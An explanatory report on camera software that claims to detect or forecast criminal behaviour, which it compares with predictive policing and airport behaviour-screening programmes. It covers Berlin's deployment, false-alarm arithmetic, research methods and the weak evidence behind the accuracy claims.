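# Cameras that forecast behaviour, and what audits of predictive policing teach about them

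## What are behaviour-forecasting cameras, and what do they share with predictive policing?

Behaviour-forecasting vision software analyses video to predict what a person will do next, or to flag behaviour that its makers treat as a sign of their next action. Police forces, transport operators and shops are interested in it because nobody can watch dozens of screens attentively for a whole shift, and because an early warning might bring an officer or guard before someone gets hurt. When its score for a scene passes a set threshold, the software alerts an operator, who looks at the picture and decides what to do.

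Police and courts have been trying to forecast crime without cameras for much longer. Some of their tools map where crime is likely, others list likely offenders, and others score defendants for judges. Researchers, inspectors and courts have examined these tools closely, but there is still little public evidence about the cameras. People therefore tend to use evidence about the older tools to predict what the cameras will do, which is reasonable only to the extent that the two are alike.

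Berlin has one of the newest camera systems. Schwarzbeck (2026) reported in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* that behaviour software went live on 28 October 2026 on 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy roundabout and underground station that the police class as a crime hotspot. Siebert (2026) wrote in *So erkennen die neuen KI-Kameras am Kriminalitätshotspot Kottbusser Tor Gewalt* that live operation started in early November with a four-week trial phase. According to Schwarzbeck (2026) in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte*, the software draws a kind of stick figure over each person and compares its movements with training examples. The software also uses the rest of the image for context. If the result looks relevant enough, a monitor in the police control room shows the scene.

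### Four tasks under one label

Sellers and politicians describe all of this as prevention. The word covers four different jobs, and they differ a lot in difficulty.

Behaviour detection recognises an act already under way rather than forecasting one. If one man punches another on a square, for example, the software picks out the movement of the arm. Markus Müller works for the German research organisation Fraunhofer, whose software runs in Mannheim. He told Berlin's state parliament in June 2026 that his team trains its system only on kicking, hitting and choking. "We do not prevent the first blow," he said, according to the verbatim record (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026). He hopes that a patrol arriving within a minute or two will stop a scuffle from ending with kicks to someone's head, which would be worthwhile.

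Anomaly detection flags video that departs from what a model has learned to treat as normal. If someone lies down on a pavement where everyone else walks, the software reports it even though nobody listed "lying down" as something to detect. This can catch events that no one thought to train for, but it also flags a great deal that is merely unusual. Müller told the same hearing that he doubted anyone could define an "atypical" movement at all. Publicity material often blurs the difference between detecting anomalies and detecting listed behaviours. *Erhöhte Sicherheit am Bahnsteig* (2026), a press release from Hamburg's underground operator, Hamburger Hochbahn, refers to exceptional events and conspicuous patterns of behaviour. Its examples are people on the tracks, people lying down, crowding and fights, all of which a developer could name in advance.

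Anticipating the next act is harder. If a man takes a rifle from the boot of his car and brings it to his shoulder, for example, the system has to send an alert before he fires. Müller said his team wants to build this function next, with the attack on the synagogue in Halle in mind. He said the existing system would not react to a man walking through a shopping street with a rifle raised. Strictly speaking, even the new function would only recognise a posture. The forecast that a shot will follow comes from the people who chose that posture. This is a safe assumption for a raised rifle, but few other postures are as good a guide to the next few seconds.

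Cameras may also be asked to infer intent. A man who walks up and down outside a public building for ten minutes may be planning a break-in or waiting for a friend, and the two look the same on video. *Surveillance in Berlin*, published by heise online, quotes a Berlin police tender for guarding government buildings that required detection of "loitering or walking around for no reason" and of "repeated appearances". Software can time how long a man stays, but "for no reason" is a claim about his mind. Other requirements in the same project are easy to measure. In *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen*, Kurz (2026) found in a leaked specification that the system must report any abandoned object that is larger than 30 centimetres and has lain there for more than 30 seconds. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the parliamentary hearing that there is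 no sensor for criminal intent, and that a camera can hardly distinguish a person running for a bus from a person running away.

Newer tools loosen the categories further by letting an operator type a question in ordinary language instead of choosing from a preset list. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report in which intelligence officers search for two men handing over a bag, or for a car that has passed the same spot several times. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," a European official told the newspaper. The operator of such a tool decides what counts as suspicious, and may change the criteria from one day to the next.

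### Where the cameras run in late 2026

In Germany, Mannheim has used behaviour software since 2018, Hamburg has tested the same system, and Berlin plans to use such software well beyond Kottbusser Tor. In reply to a written question from Vasili Franco, a Green member of the Berlin parliament, the city's interior department said that the Warschauer Brücke should follow by the end of 2026, and Alexanderplatz and Görlitzer Park in 2027 (Franco, 2026, *KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften*).

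In May 2023, France passed a law authorising a trial of algorithmic video, with the Paris Olympics in mind. The Sénat, the upper house, judged the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or dropping it, and an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, proposed extending the trial to the end of 2030. A report of the Assemblée nationale also supports a bill that would allow such software in shops, under the safeguards of the 2023 law.

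Transport operators mostly want to detect people in places where they should not be. Hamburger Hochbahn is continuing its pilot at two stations and plans to add two more. Berlin's operator uses detection cameras in tunnels and on tracks at 16 underground stations and expects to reach 23 by the end of the year, according to The Berliner's *BVG Plans to Expand AI Surveillance Cameras*. heise online's *Algorithms on Patrol* describes Bremen's plans to analyse passengers inside its trams in real time. In 2024, the South Korean state research institute ETRI presented Dejaview, a system that combines live camera footage with past crime records to estimate where an offence is likely.

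Of these systems, the Korean one comes closest to forecasting in the full sense. The stated aim at Kottbusser Tor is to notice assaults and helpless people early, which is behaviour detection. However, Schwarzbeck points out that Berlin, unlike Mannheim, has no list of the movements its software looks for.

### The older forecasting tools

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where and when crime will occur in order to direct patrols. It uses a police department's own records of past offences, usually the type, place and time of each. It produces a map that marks a few small areas, often about the size of a city block, as the riskiest for the coming shift. Officers patrol these areas when they are not busy with other work. PredPol, an American product, is the best-known example.

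Person-based predictive policing uses software to score or rank individuals as likely offenders or victims, as with the list that Chicago police kept for several years. The software draws on each person's history with the police, including arrests, convictions, supposed gang membership, shootings in which they were the victim, and sometimes the names of people arrested with them. Officers may then visit the people ranked near the top, watch them more closely, or offer them help. People on these lists often do not know they are on them.

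A pretrial risk tool gives a judge a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested if released. It typically draws on age, the current charge, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates, and some tools add answers from an interview. The judge considers the score when deciding on release, bail or detention. Researchers have argued most about a tool called COMPAS. Pretrial tools are practical to check because it becomes clear within months whether a released defendant came back to court. This check covers only the defendants whom the judge released, since nobody learns what the others would have done.

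### Counting hits and false alarms

A few measures are enough to assess all of these tools. At the Berlin hearing, Marx assumed a deliberately low figure of 100,000 passers-by a day at Alexanderplatz, and 100 or perhaps 1,000 real incidents. The example here uses the lower number of incidents and assumes that the software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless scenes. Both percentages are invented.

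| | Real incident | Harmless scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is how common the event is among everything examined, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1 percent. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8 percent, so an operator would dismiss about eleven false alerts for each correct one.

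Precision is low in this example because harmless scenes outnumber incidents by a thousand to one, not because the software is faulty. Even a small error rate among harmless scenes produces many more false alerts than true ones. The software still classifies 99 percent of scenes correctly, and a seller could truthfully advertise that figure, although software that never sent an alert would score 99.9 percent. If half the clips in a test showed a fight, the same software's precision would rise to 99 percent, so a buyer can learn little from a good demonstration about how it would perform in a public square.

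It also matters which measure a contract names. The tender for Berlin's government buildings allows a "false alarm rate" of up to 25 percent, heise online reports. Marx took this to mean that three in four alerts should be real, a precision of 75 percent. To reach that in the example above, the software could make only 30 mistakes among 99,900 harmless scenes, a false positive rate of 0.03 percent. Marx told the committee that research on real footage is nowhere near the rates required. With 1,000 incidents a day instead of 100, a false positive rate of 0.3 percent would be enough. If the tender's 25 percent is instead read as a false positive rate, it would allow about 25,000 false alerts a day.

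A correct alert can still be useless. Philipp Knopp, a social scientist at Chemnitz University of Technology who studied the Hamburg test, told the hearing that officers there had mentioned alerts for children kicking footballs. These alerts correctly identified kicks. Operational relevance measures whether a technically correct alert gave staff a reason to act.

Calibration applies to scores, and so mainly to the pretrial tools. A score is calibrated if people who receive it have the predicted outcome equally often, whatever their group. If 40 of every 100 white defendants with a score of six are later rearrested, then 40 of every 100 Black defendants with that score should be too. A calibrated tool can still raise false alarms more often in one group than in another.

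### Audits, evaluation studies and lawsuits

Evidence about these systems comes from audits, evaluation studies and lawsuits. An auditor, who may be an inspector, a journalist or an academic, checks a system's records to see whom it flagged, how often it was right and whether staff followed the rules. Audits are good at finding errors, but they cannot show what would have happened without the system. Evaluation studies estimate that by comparing places, days or people with the system to similar ones without it, ideally assigned at random. Lawsuits test whether the use was legal. They can force the release of documents that no researcher would obtain, but a court may strike down an accurate tool or uphold a useless one, because accuracy is often not in dispute.

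The Greens and the Left have already gone to court to challenge the Berlin police law that allows the cameras. The city's interior department told Franco that it does not intend to commission an independent evaluation because the product is established and many other customers use it. The police and the contractor will assess its performance together. The law also requires a review of crime trends at each site at least every two years, but a fall in crime at Kottbusser Tor would be hard to attribute to the software because the area is also a weapons ban zone with a police station on the square.

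### How far the comparison carries

The first reason to apply lessons from predictive policing to behaviour-forecasting cameras is that both try to predict rare events. Shootings, burglaries and stabbings are rare in both databases and video footage, so false alarms accumulate in the same way.

Police judgement also influences the camera systems at several points. Berlin puts the cameras in places that the police have classed as crime-ridden, so past records help to decide who gets filmed, much as they decide which blocks a crime map highlights. Berlin's police law allows recordings of passers-by to be used to train commercial software, and the city will judge the system's performance partly on feedback from the officers who use it. Both kinds of tool prompt police to act on people who may have done nothing. Schwarzbeck notes that officers at Kottbusser Tor may check people without any specific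 grounds, so whoever watches the monitor can order a search without having seen an offence.

The argument against comparing the two starts with their data. A crime map contains only past records of what the police heard about or went looking for. A camera records the scene in front of it, including people with no police history. The stick figure has no arrest record and, Müller stressed, no skin colour. Berlin's law excludes remote biometric identification and forbids the software from triggering any official measure by itself. A mistaken alert should therefore be resolved within minutes, whereas being on a list can affect someone for years. Müller compared his system to a member of the public ringing the emergency number. Tens of thousands of such calls turn out to be nothing, he said, and the police deal with them.

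This defence works for software that detects punches, because the operator can check the video to see whether anyone threw one. A commander has no such check on a forecast for next Tuesday. The defence is weak for software that reports people loitering for no reason, since the video shows a man walking up and down but not what he wants. If a patrol arrives and nothing happens, the alert may have been false or the patrol may have put him off, and the video cannot show which. Crime maps have the same problem when a block stays quiet after officers visit. The lessons of predictive policing therefore apply most to cameras said to anticipate behaviour or read intentions. For cameras that recognise a kick, the main lesson that carries over is the arithmetic of rare events.

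## How does software get from video to a forecast?

Most behaviour software follows the same steps, whether it is meant to detect a fight or predict one. The Korea Times' *Korean schools deploy AI surveillance to stop bullying in real time* (2026) describes such a system at a high school in Seoul. A monitor in the control room showed a blue square following each student on the playing field. When two students appeared to push each other, the software marked a possible fight on the screen and sent an alert to an administrator's phone.

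### From pixels to an alert

First, a neural network searches each frame for people and draws a box around each one. Tracking software then links the boxes from frame to frame by comparing their position and appearance, so that each person keeps the same ID number. The tracker sometimes swaps two people's numbers when they cross paths. This hardly affects the detection of a punch, which is over in a second, but it can stop a loitering alarm from working because the timer restarts whenever a person's number changes.

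The next step is pose extraction, in which another network estimates where each person's joints are, typically using 17 points such as the shoulders, elbows, wrists and knees. Lines between the points form the stick figure familiar from Berlin. This reduces a person to a few dozen numbers per frame. It leaves out the face and clothing, which helps privacy, but it also leaves out anything the person is holding, such as a knife. *MA-CBP* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that software which judges theft by posture alone may misjudge unusual but legal behaviour. Many research systems skip the stick figure and feed the whole image into a network. That keeps the knife, but it also includes the background, which causes other problems.

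A raised arm in a single frame could be part of a punch or a wave. The classifier therefore takes a window of video, usually a second or more, and gives each behaviour a score between 0 and 1. The windows overlap, so an act that is cut off at the end of one window falls inside the next. The software usually smooths the scores over neighbouring windows and sends an alert when the result passes a set threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the software catches more real events but also flags more harmless scenes.

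Whether this chain produces a forecast depends on the clips that the developers used for training. If they used clips of punches, a high score means that the video probably shows a punch. To forecast punches, they would need clips that stop before the punch, along with clips of people who behaved the same way and never threw one. Clips of the second kind are scarce because hardly anyone labels footage in which nothing happened.

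### Learning from whole videos

Marking the exact seconds of every crime in a large video collection takes a lot of work. Weakly supervised anomaly detection avoids most of it by labelling each video only as containing something abnormal or not. Waqas Sultani, Chen Chen and Mubarak Shah established the approach in 2018 with a training method and a dataset, UCF-Crime, that most later research relies on.

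UCF-Crime holds 1,900 long, unedited surveillance videos. Some are normal, and the rest show one of 13 kinds of event: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosion, fighting, road accident, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing or vandalism. Each training video has only a label for the whole video. For the 290 test videos, 140 abnormal and 150 normal, annotators also marked the frames where each event starts and ends. Researchers treat the first marked frame as the event's onset.

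The training method cuts each video into segments and has a network score every segment. It then compares the highest score in an abnormal video with the highest score in a normal one. A ranking loss penalises the network unless the abnormal video's top score is higher by a set margin, usually 1:

loss = max(0, 1 − top score in abnormal video + top score in normal video)

If the highest-scoring segment of a robbery video scores 0.7 and that of a quiet street video scores 0.4, the loss is 0.7. Training then adjusts the network to raise the first score and lower the second. Two other terms in the loss discourage abrupt changes in score between segments and high scores throughout a video. Over many pairs, the network should learn to pick out the robbery, since the quiet street doesn't have one. But the quiet street may not have a cash register either, and the loss doesn't prevent the network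 from learning to recognise shops instead.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent. *Latent Clarity* (Samad, 2026) reports that these methods have improved from 75.4 to 88.15 percent on UCF-Crime. Even the higher figure doesn't show that a detector is usable, because AUC takes no account of how rare crimes are. If the scores of normal and abnormal frames follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 88 percent that catches nine in ten abnormal frames will also flag about 35 percent of normal ones. The invented software in the Alexanderplatz example flagged 1 percent and still produced eleven false alerts for every real one.

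### Why a good detector may be a poor forecaster

A test of forecasting has to cut the video before the act begins. The standard UCF-Crime test includes the act, so it tests detection. It also penalises early warnings, because frames before the marked onset are labelled normal and a high score five seconds before it counts as an error.

The same distinction between detecting and forecasting applies to road-safety systems. According to ETRI Webzine, the magazine of the South Korean research institute behind Dejaview, earlier pedestrian systems warned drivers only after someone had stepped into the road, and the institute built a replacement to warn them sooner. A pedestrian's path over the next second or two depends largely on speed and direction, whereas a theft depends on what someone wants, which may not be visible on video.

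It is also unclear exactly when events in UCF-Crime start. Samad notes that the marked stretches often last more than 30 seconds, although the violent movement itself takes one or two. If a robber enters a shop with a gun already drawn, one annotator might mark the start at the door and another at the counter. A claim to have predicted a crime half a second before it started therefore depends on a judgement that could easily vary by more than that. The annotators also knew how each video ended, unlike the operator of a live camera.

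### Surprise as an alarm

The second family of methods does make forecasts, but only of the next few frames of video. Developers train a model, often on normal footage alone, to predict these frames from the last few. When the camera is running, the software compares each prediction with the frames that arrive. People walking along a pavement are easy to predict, so the error stays small. When someone falls or lashes out, the error jumps, and the software treats the jump as a sign of something abnormal.

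Predicting every pixel is wasteful, because a model can fail on rustling leaves as badly as on a fight. Newer models instead predict an internal representation, a list of numbers that summarises what is in each part of the picture. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, is trained to predict the representation of parts of a video that are hidden from it, so it can ignore unpredictable detail.

The software raises an alarm when movement differs from its forecast. By then the unexpected movement has already started, so the method offers fast detection rather than advance warning. Like other anomaly detection, it also flags behaviour that is merely unusual, and it can miss a practised pickpocket, who moves much like everyone else on the platform.

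### Asking a language model what happens next

Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, have made a third approach possible. Developers use a general model of this kind to describe the scene, then use a language model to assess the description, instead of training a network on crimes.

*MoniTor* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) asks for a forecast most directly. The system writes several captions for each frame, keeps those that best match the picture, and has a language model condense them into a short summary. It then prompts the language model: "If you are a law enforcement agency, predict what might happen next." A list of possible events follows, from abuse and arson to theft and vandalism. When the next frame arrives, the language model scores it using this prediction, summaries of earlier frames, and definitions of the anomalies from Wikipedia.

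The full system reached an AUC of 82.57 percent on UCF-Crime, against 76.06 percent for a stripped-down version. Adding only the prediction step raised the stripped-down version to 78.30 percent. These detection scores show that predicting the next frame helps the model judge that frame, but they don't measure how often the predictions came true. The system is also too slow for practical use as a forecast. It handles a new frame about every half-second, but each score arrives 6.5 seconds late, well after the predicted moment. The prompt may also bias the model towards predicting crime, because it lists a dozen crimes and tells the model to act as the police.

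*QVAD* (Bekit, Karim and colleagues, 2026) has one model question another about what is happening now, rather than about the future. The system picks eight frames with plenty of movement from each 128-frame window. A small vision-language model describes them, and a language model estimates the probability that something is wrong. If the estimate is below 0.7, the language model writes a follow-up question, such as whether the person is inserting an object into the car. Two rounds of questions raised the AUC on UCF-Crime from 77.23 to 84.28 percent. The models are small enough to run on a cheap computer next to the camera.

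The questioning is biased towards suspicion. It continues while the language model classifies the scene as harmless and stops at the first suspicious verdict, so a hasty suspicion is never rechecked. One clip presented as a success, Arrest07, shows a person sitting on the floor with two others standing over him. The first verdict was "normal". The language model then generated a question about whether anyone was restraining or threatening the seated person, the vision model's answer was yes, and the verdict changed to assault. This counted as correct because UCF-Crime classes an arrest as an anomaly, but in a police control room the same verdict would be an alert about the police.

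Liu and colleagues have the strongest claim to early warning. Their MA-CBP system uses three programs, which they call agents. The first captions five frames out of every hundred, and the second merges the captions into a running history of the scene. The third combines this history with eight recent frames and describes who is doing what, where, and why it looks criminal. In one test, the researchers gave the system only the footage between the first suspicious behaviour and the clear start of a crime. It scored 0.88 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity, while the best of three rival systems scored 0.36.

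There are good reasons to distrust this result. The crime clips come from two surveillance collections, UCF-Crime and a robbery dataset called CamNuvem, while the normal clips come from MSVD, a set of short YouTube videos collected for captioning research. A model could score well by telling grainy security footage from YouTube videos, and MA-CBP, unlike its rivals, had trained on this mixture. The scores also look odd, because they would mean that crimes are easier to recognise before they happen. On the main test, which included the crimes, the system's F1 ranged from 0.63 for burglary and shoplifting to 0.87 for robbery.

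Even without the problem of mixed sources, the test would leave out innocent people whose behaviour looks suspicious, who matter most for false alarms. Annotators picked out suspicious behaviour in videos they knew ended in a crime. In the example the researchers show, the system accuses a man of shoplifting because he keeps returning to a display of glasses, handles a pair and glances around. He did steal them, but plenty of customers choose glasses this way, and the test contained no matching set of honest customers.

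### Half a second of warning

Samad, who works at the company Sigmind.ai in Dhaka, published a more careful test in July 2026. It is one of the few to measure how the result changes with the time left before a crime.

The system takes a clip of 16 frames, about one second of video. From the first half of the clip, V-JEPA 2 predicts a representation of the second half. Two more networks turn the real first half and the predicted second half into a position in a space that also contains short text descriptions, and the system picks the closest of 14 categories: the 13 kinds of event in UCF-Crime, or normal. Random guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time. For 561 videos in which the start of the event was marked, the test used clips that ended at that moment or up to five seconds before it.

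Samad compared three versions. The ungated version always answers. The gated version answers only when V-JEPA 2's prediction error is more than two standard deviations above its level in the calm period at least three seconds before onset. The context-only control replaces the predicted half of the window with a second copy of the first half. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Seconds before onset | Ungated | Gated | Context only | Windows where the gate opened |
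|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9% | 37.0% | 33.3% | 108 of 561 |
| 0.5 | 32.9% | 36.5% | 27.6% | 123 of 554 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 30.2% | 106 of 544 |
| 1.5 | 34.4% | 34.6% | 31.9% | 113 of 541 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 29.3% | 26.7% | 116 of 538 |
| 3 | 32.8% | no answer | – | 0 of 528 |
| 5 | 33.5% | no answer | – | 0 of 508 |

In the table's ungated column, the system identifies the right category about a third of the time, more than four times the rate of guessing. It does slightly better five seconds before the crime than at the moment it starts. If it relied on people's movements, its accuracy should rise as the crime approaches. The lack of a rise suggests that it relies on the scene instead. A supermarket aisle points to shoplifting and a petrol station to robbery, whatever the people there are doing. Samad draws the same conclusion and presents it as a warning to the whole field. A researcher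 who tested only the five-second window could have claimed that the software predicts crimes five seconds ahead.

The control keeps the shop, the people and their positions and removes only the predicted movement, so any advantage over the control must come from the prediction. At half a second that advantage is 8.9 percentage points, the largest in the table, while the other 27.6 points require no forecast.

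The 8.9-point gain rests on very few cases. The gate opened in 123 windows, of which the system got about 45 right and the control about 34. If these were separate samples, the gap would be about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be luck. Both versions were tested on the same windows, so a paired comparison might give stronger evidence. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the gain, but it comes from shuffling the category labels. That tests whether the gated system beats guessing, so a system that only recognised petrol stations would pass too. However, the gated version beat the control at all five lead times where it gave answers, and on a second dataset, XD-Violence, it did so by up to 4.5 points without retraining.

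The paper also treats the gate staying shut at three and five seconds as evidence that the system does not raise false alarms. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the baseline for "unusually high" comes from those same calm windows. If the baseline was worked out separately for each video, from two windows, neither could be two standard deviations above their average, so the gate would stay shut whatever the video showed. The lead-time test also left out videos in which no crime follows, so it gives no false positive rate.

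Taken at face value, the system gave the right answer half a second ahead in about 8 percent of the videos, because the gate stayed shut in most of them. In a separate detection test on whole videos, it reached an AUC of about 79 percent for explosions and road accidents. For shoplifting and burglary, where advance warning would be most useful, the AUC was only about 40 percent, which is worse than guessing. Half a second might be enough to trigger an airbag, but a guard would need longer than that just to turn towards the screen.

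### Knowing when to speak up

Large general-purpose models might do better, because they can reason about a scene as well as recognise it. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them in October 2026 as assistants that watch a live video and decide for themselves when to speak. One task used UCF-Crime videos, whose rough start and end times the researchers had corrected by hand. The model had to raise an alert once criminal or suspicious behaviour became detectable. The task therefore tests timely detection, although the paper lists it under prediction. A companion task with dashboard cameras is closer to forecasting, because the model had to give a warning before a collision.

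The scoring was lenient about delay, with a correct warning that came ten seconds late still earning about 61 percent of the marks. Repeated alerts lowered the score more, because the researchers divided it by the number of replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did best on crime, scoring 54 out of 100 when early alerts could not earn credit and 62 when they could. It gave no alert in 37 percent of the periods when one was needed. When it did respond, its first warning typically came 9.6 seconds after one was justified.

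Weaker models sent too many alerts or too few. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model, sent three or more alerts in 40 percent of the crime periods. VideoChat3, which its developers had trained for live video, missed 88 percent of them. Giving models more frames per second generally made their crime scores worse, even though it should help with fast events. These results probably understate what was possible by late 2026, because Cui and colleagues did not test the newest frontier models and gave GPT-5.6-Luna only the latest 16 frames, at one per second, so a punch could begin and end between two frames.

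On the collision task, the same model scored 56 and 75. The larger gap between the two scores means that many of its warnings came before the researchers thought the evidence justified one. A driver may want such an early warning about an approaching car, but an early warning about a man standing in an alley means sending a patrol to someone who has given no reason for it.

### What Dejaview predicted

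The best-known number in this field is 82.8 percent, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers build AI-powered security systems that predict criminal behavior* presented as the claimed accuracy of South Korea's Dejaview "in predicting felonies with CCTV monitoring". A reader would assume the software monitored people and made correct predictions about them that often.

The developer, ETRI, instead attributes the figure on its own page to a performance test of a "predictive crime map" by South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association. ETRI built the map with Seocho, a district of Seoul, from 32,656 past incidents. It shows how likely an incident is in each area at each time of day. This is place-based predictive policing, except that the forecast guides where camera operators look rather than where patrol cars go.

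*Seocho-gu, the Nation's First to Use 'Predictive Crime Map' for Targeted Prevention* (Park, January 2022) explains how the operators used the map. The district had about 4,080 cameras, and each operator was responsible for about 650. If the map showed a cluster of past thefts on a street around 11 p.m., the operator would watch people walking there more closely. The mapped incidents included traffic accidents and fires as well as violent crimes, so calling them all "felonies" was inaccurate.

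ETRI does not explain what the map got right 82.8 percent of the time. It gives no false alarm rate, and its page has no baseline for comparison. The phrase "of all crime risks" in the headline sounds like sensitivity, the share of actual incidents that fell in areas the map shaded. But a map that shaded four-fifths of the district at random would also catch about four-fifths of the incidents. A fair test would compare the new map with a simple count of last year's incidents on each street, with both shading the same amount of the district. Crime clusters so heavily in the same places that the simple count might do nearly as well.

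Forecasting from behaviour was part of the plan from the start. In January 2020, Hwang's *Tracking Electronic Ankle Bracelets with CCTV* reported that the institute hoped to predict "up to 80%" of risks, using court rulings, real crime footage and acted scenes as training data. The same month, Park's *Seocho-gu, the First in the Nation to Use Crime Prediction AI* described an alarm going off at 2 a.m. over a man in an alley who had not done anything, and said the district hoped to start using the technology that July. Two years later, the district was still planning to introduce the comparison of live video with past crimes.

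ETRI now says that Dejaview makes this comparison. It also lists a tool that uses the movements of people under supervision to estimate their risk of reoffending. ETRI gives no test results for either.

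## Can criminal intent be read from movement and expression?

A camera can forecast a crime from someone's behaviour only if the behaviour reveals the plan. Suppose a man on a station platform means to stab somebody. The plan has to change how he looks or moves, perhaps by making him pace or sweat. People with innocent reasons to pace, such as a late train, must do it much less often. The signs must also appear early enough for a guard to reach him before he attacks. If any of these conditions isn't met, a better camera or a larger model won't help.

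Most people flagged for looking nervous would be innocent, because innocent passengers far outnumber attackers. Suppose 80 percent of attackers look nervous and 20 percent of other passengers do. A nervous-looking passenger is then about four times as likely as the average passenger to be an attacker. But if one passenger in a million is an attacker, that raises the chance to only about four in a million.

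### Looking for fear at the airport

The largest test of the idea used people instead of software. In 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques). By 2012 it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007. These figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

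Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and adding up points for signs of stress, fear or deception. They searched anyone who reached a set total and chatted to them about their trip. The search and conversation took 13 minutes on average. Officers called the police if the passenger's score passed a second threshold or if they found a false document. TSA assumed in its planning that an officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds.

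The Intercept (2015) published the confidential checklist. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms scored one point each, a "cold penetrating stare" scored two, and appearing to be in disguise scored three. Arriving late for a flight also counted. Officers subtracted two points for an apparent married couple if both were over 55. TSA replied that no single behaviour would get anyone referred, but a former manager in the programme said virtually every passenger would show several of the listed behaviours.

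GAO had already counted the results up to August 2008 in a 2010 review. The 2013 review added two later years at 49 airports.

| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers referred for extra screening | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Passed on to police | 14,104 | about 8,700 |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of referrals | 0.7% | 0.6% |

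Even these arrests provide little evidence about terrorism. In the earlier period, 427 were for being in the country illegally and 209 for outstanding warrants. TSA officials could not link any of the arrests to a threat to aviation. At least 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times. GAO suggested studying checkpoint video of such people, which might show what terrorists have in common or that they generally don't stand out.

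### The study that was meant to settle it

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, published a validation study in April 2011. It compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had picked by their behaviour with 71,589 picked at random. Depending on the outcome measured, SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, meaning one who carried false documents or serious prohibited items, or who was arrested.

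This result is weak evidence because officers knew which passengers were in which group and did not treat the groups alike. Passengers picked for their behaviour began the search with enough points for a referral, while the others began at or near zero. The threshold for calling the police was the same for both groups, so the first group was more likely to meet a police officer and therefore to be arrested. Some officers also called out "random" numbers they had made up themselves. GAO concluded that the study could not show whether SPOT worked.

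The study also tested the signs individually and reported that 14 of 41 were linked to a high-risk outcome. When GAO reanalysed the full data, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers with no high-risk outcome. Neither count is very reliable, because the database lacked proper error checks and accepted only eight behaviours per passenger.

Research on lying gave little reason to expect better. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies, in which people detected deception with 54 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One meta-analysis found that police training made no difference to accuracy. Another found that people tend to move less when they lie, although most people expect the opposite.

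A small study of a similar programme abroad suggests that observers may be responding to passengers' physical attributes instead. Officers there sent more passengers for questioning when they selected them by behaviour than when they selected them at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical attributes. They put the original result down to profiling.

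DHS objected that laboratory research doesn't reproduce the stakes of an airport. The objection is fair for experiments in which students lie for small rewards, but the research also included police interviews with an accused murderer. DHS also said that SPOT looked for fear and stress and did not try to identify liars or terrorists. That makes SPOT harder to justify, because someone still has to show that frightened passengers are more dangerous than others. According to the programme's own strategic plan, its purpose was to find people who intended harm.

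TSA later cut the list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources for them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources offered valid evidence, and they covered eight signs. After a decade of national use, TSA had no good evidence for the other 28, though they might still work.

### Measuring "malintent" with sensors

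DHS also tried to replace the officers' observations with instruments. Its FAST project (Future Attribute Screening Technology) measured heart rate, gaze and other bodily signals without touching the passenger. An algorithm turned them into what DHS called an "objective recommendation for secondary screening". Weinberger reported in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S* (2011) that the department claimed about 70 percent accuracy in the laboratory and had finished a first round of field tests.

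In These Times' *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'* describes a 2008 laboratory test in which volunteers were assigned roles with or without harmful intent. Someone told to smuggle a device past a machine may well be nervous, but an honest traveller may be too. The psychologist Tom Ormerod told Weinberger that even a fingerprint check at immigration raises most people's heart rates. If FAST wrongly flagged 30 percent of innocent passengers, an airport with 100,000 passengers a day would have to search about 30,000 of them.

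### What a face gives away

SPOT and FAST both assumed that observers can tell what a person feels. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on faces. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but often don't, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. A scowl is therefore weak evidence of anger and even weaker evidence of a planned assault.

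Later work has mostly refined this finding. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. Other participants rated the photographs with and without the scenarios, and the scenarios affected which emotions they inferred.

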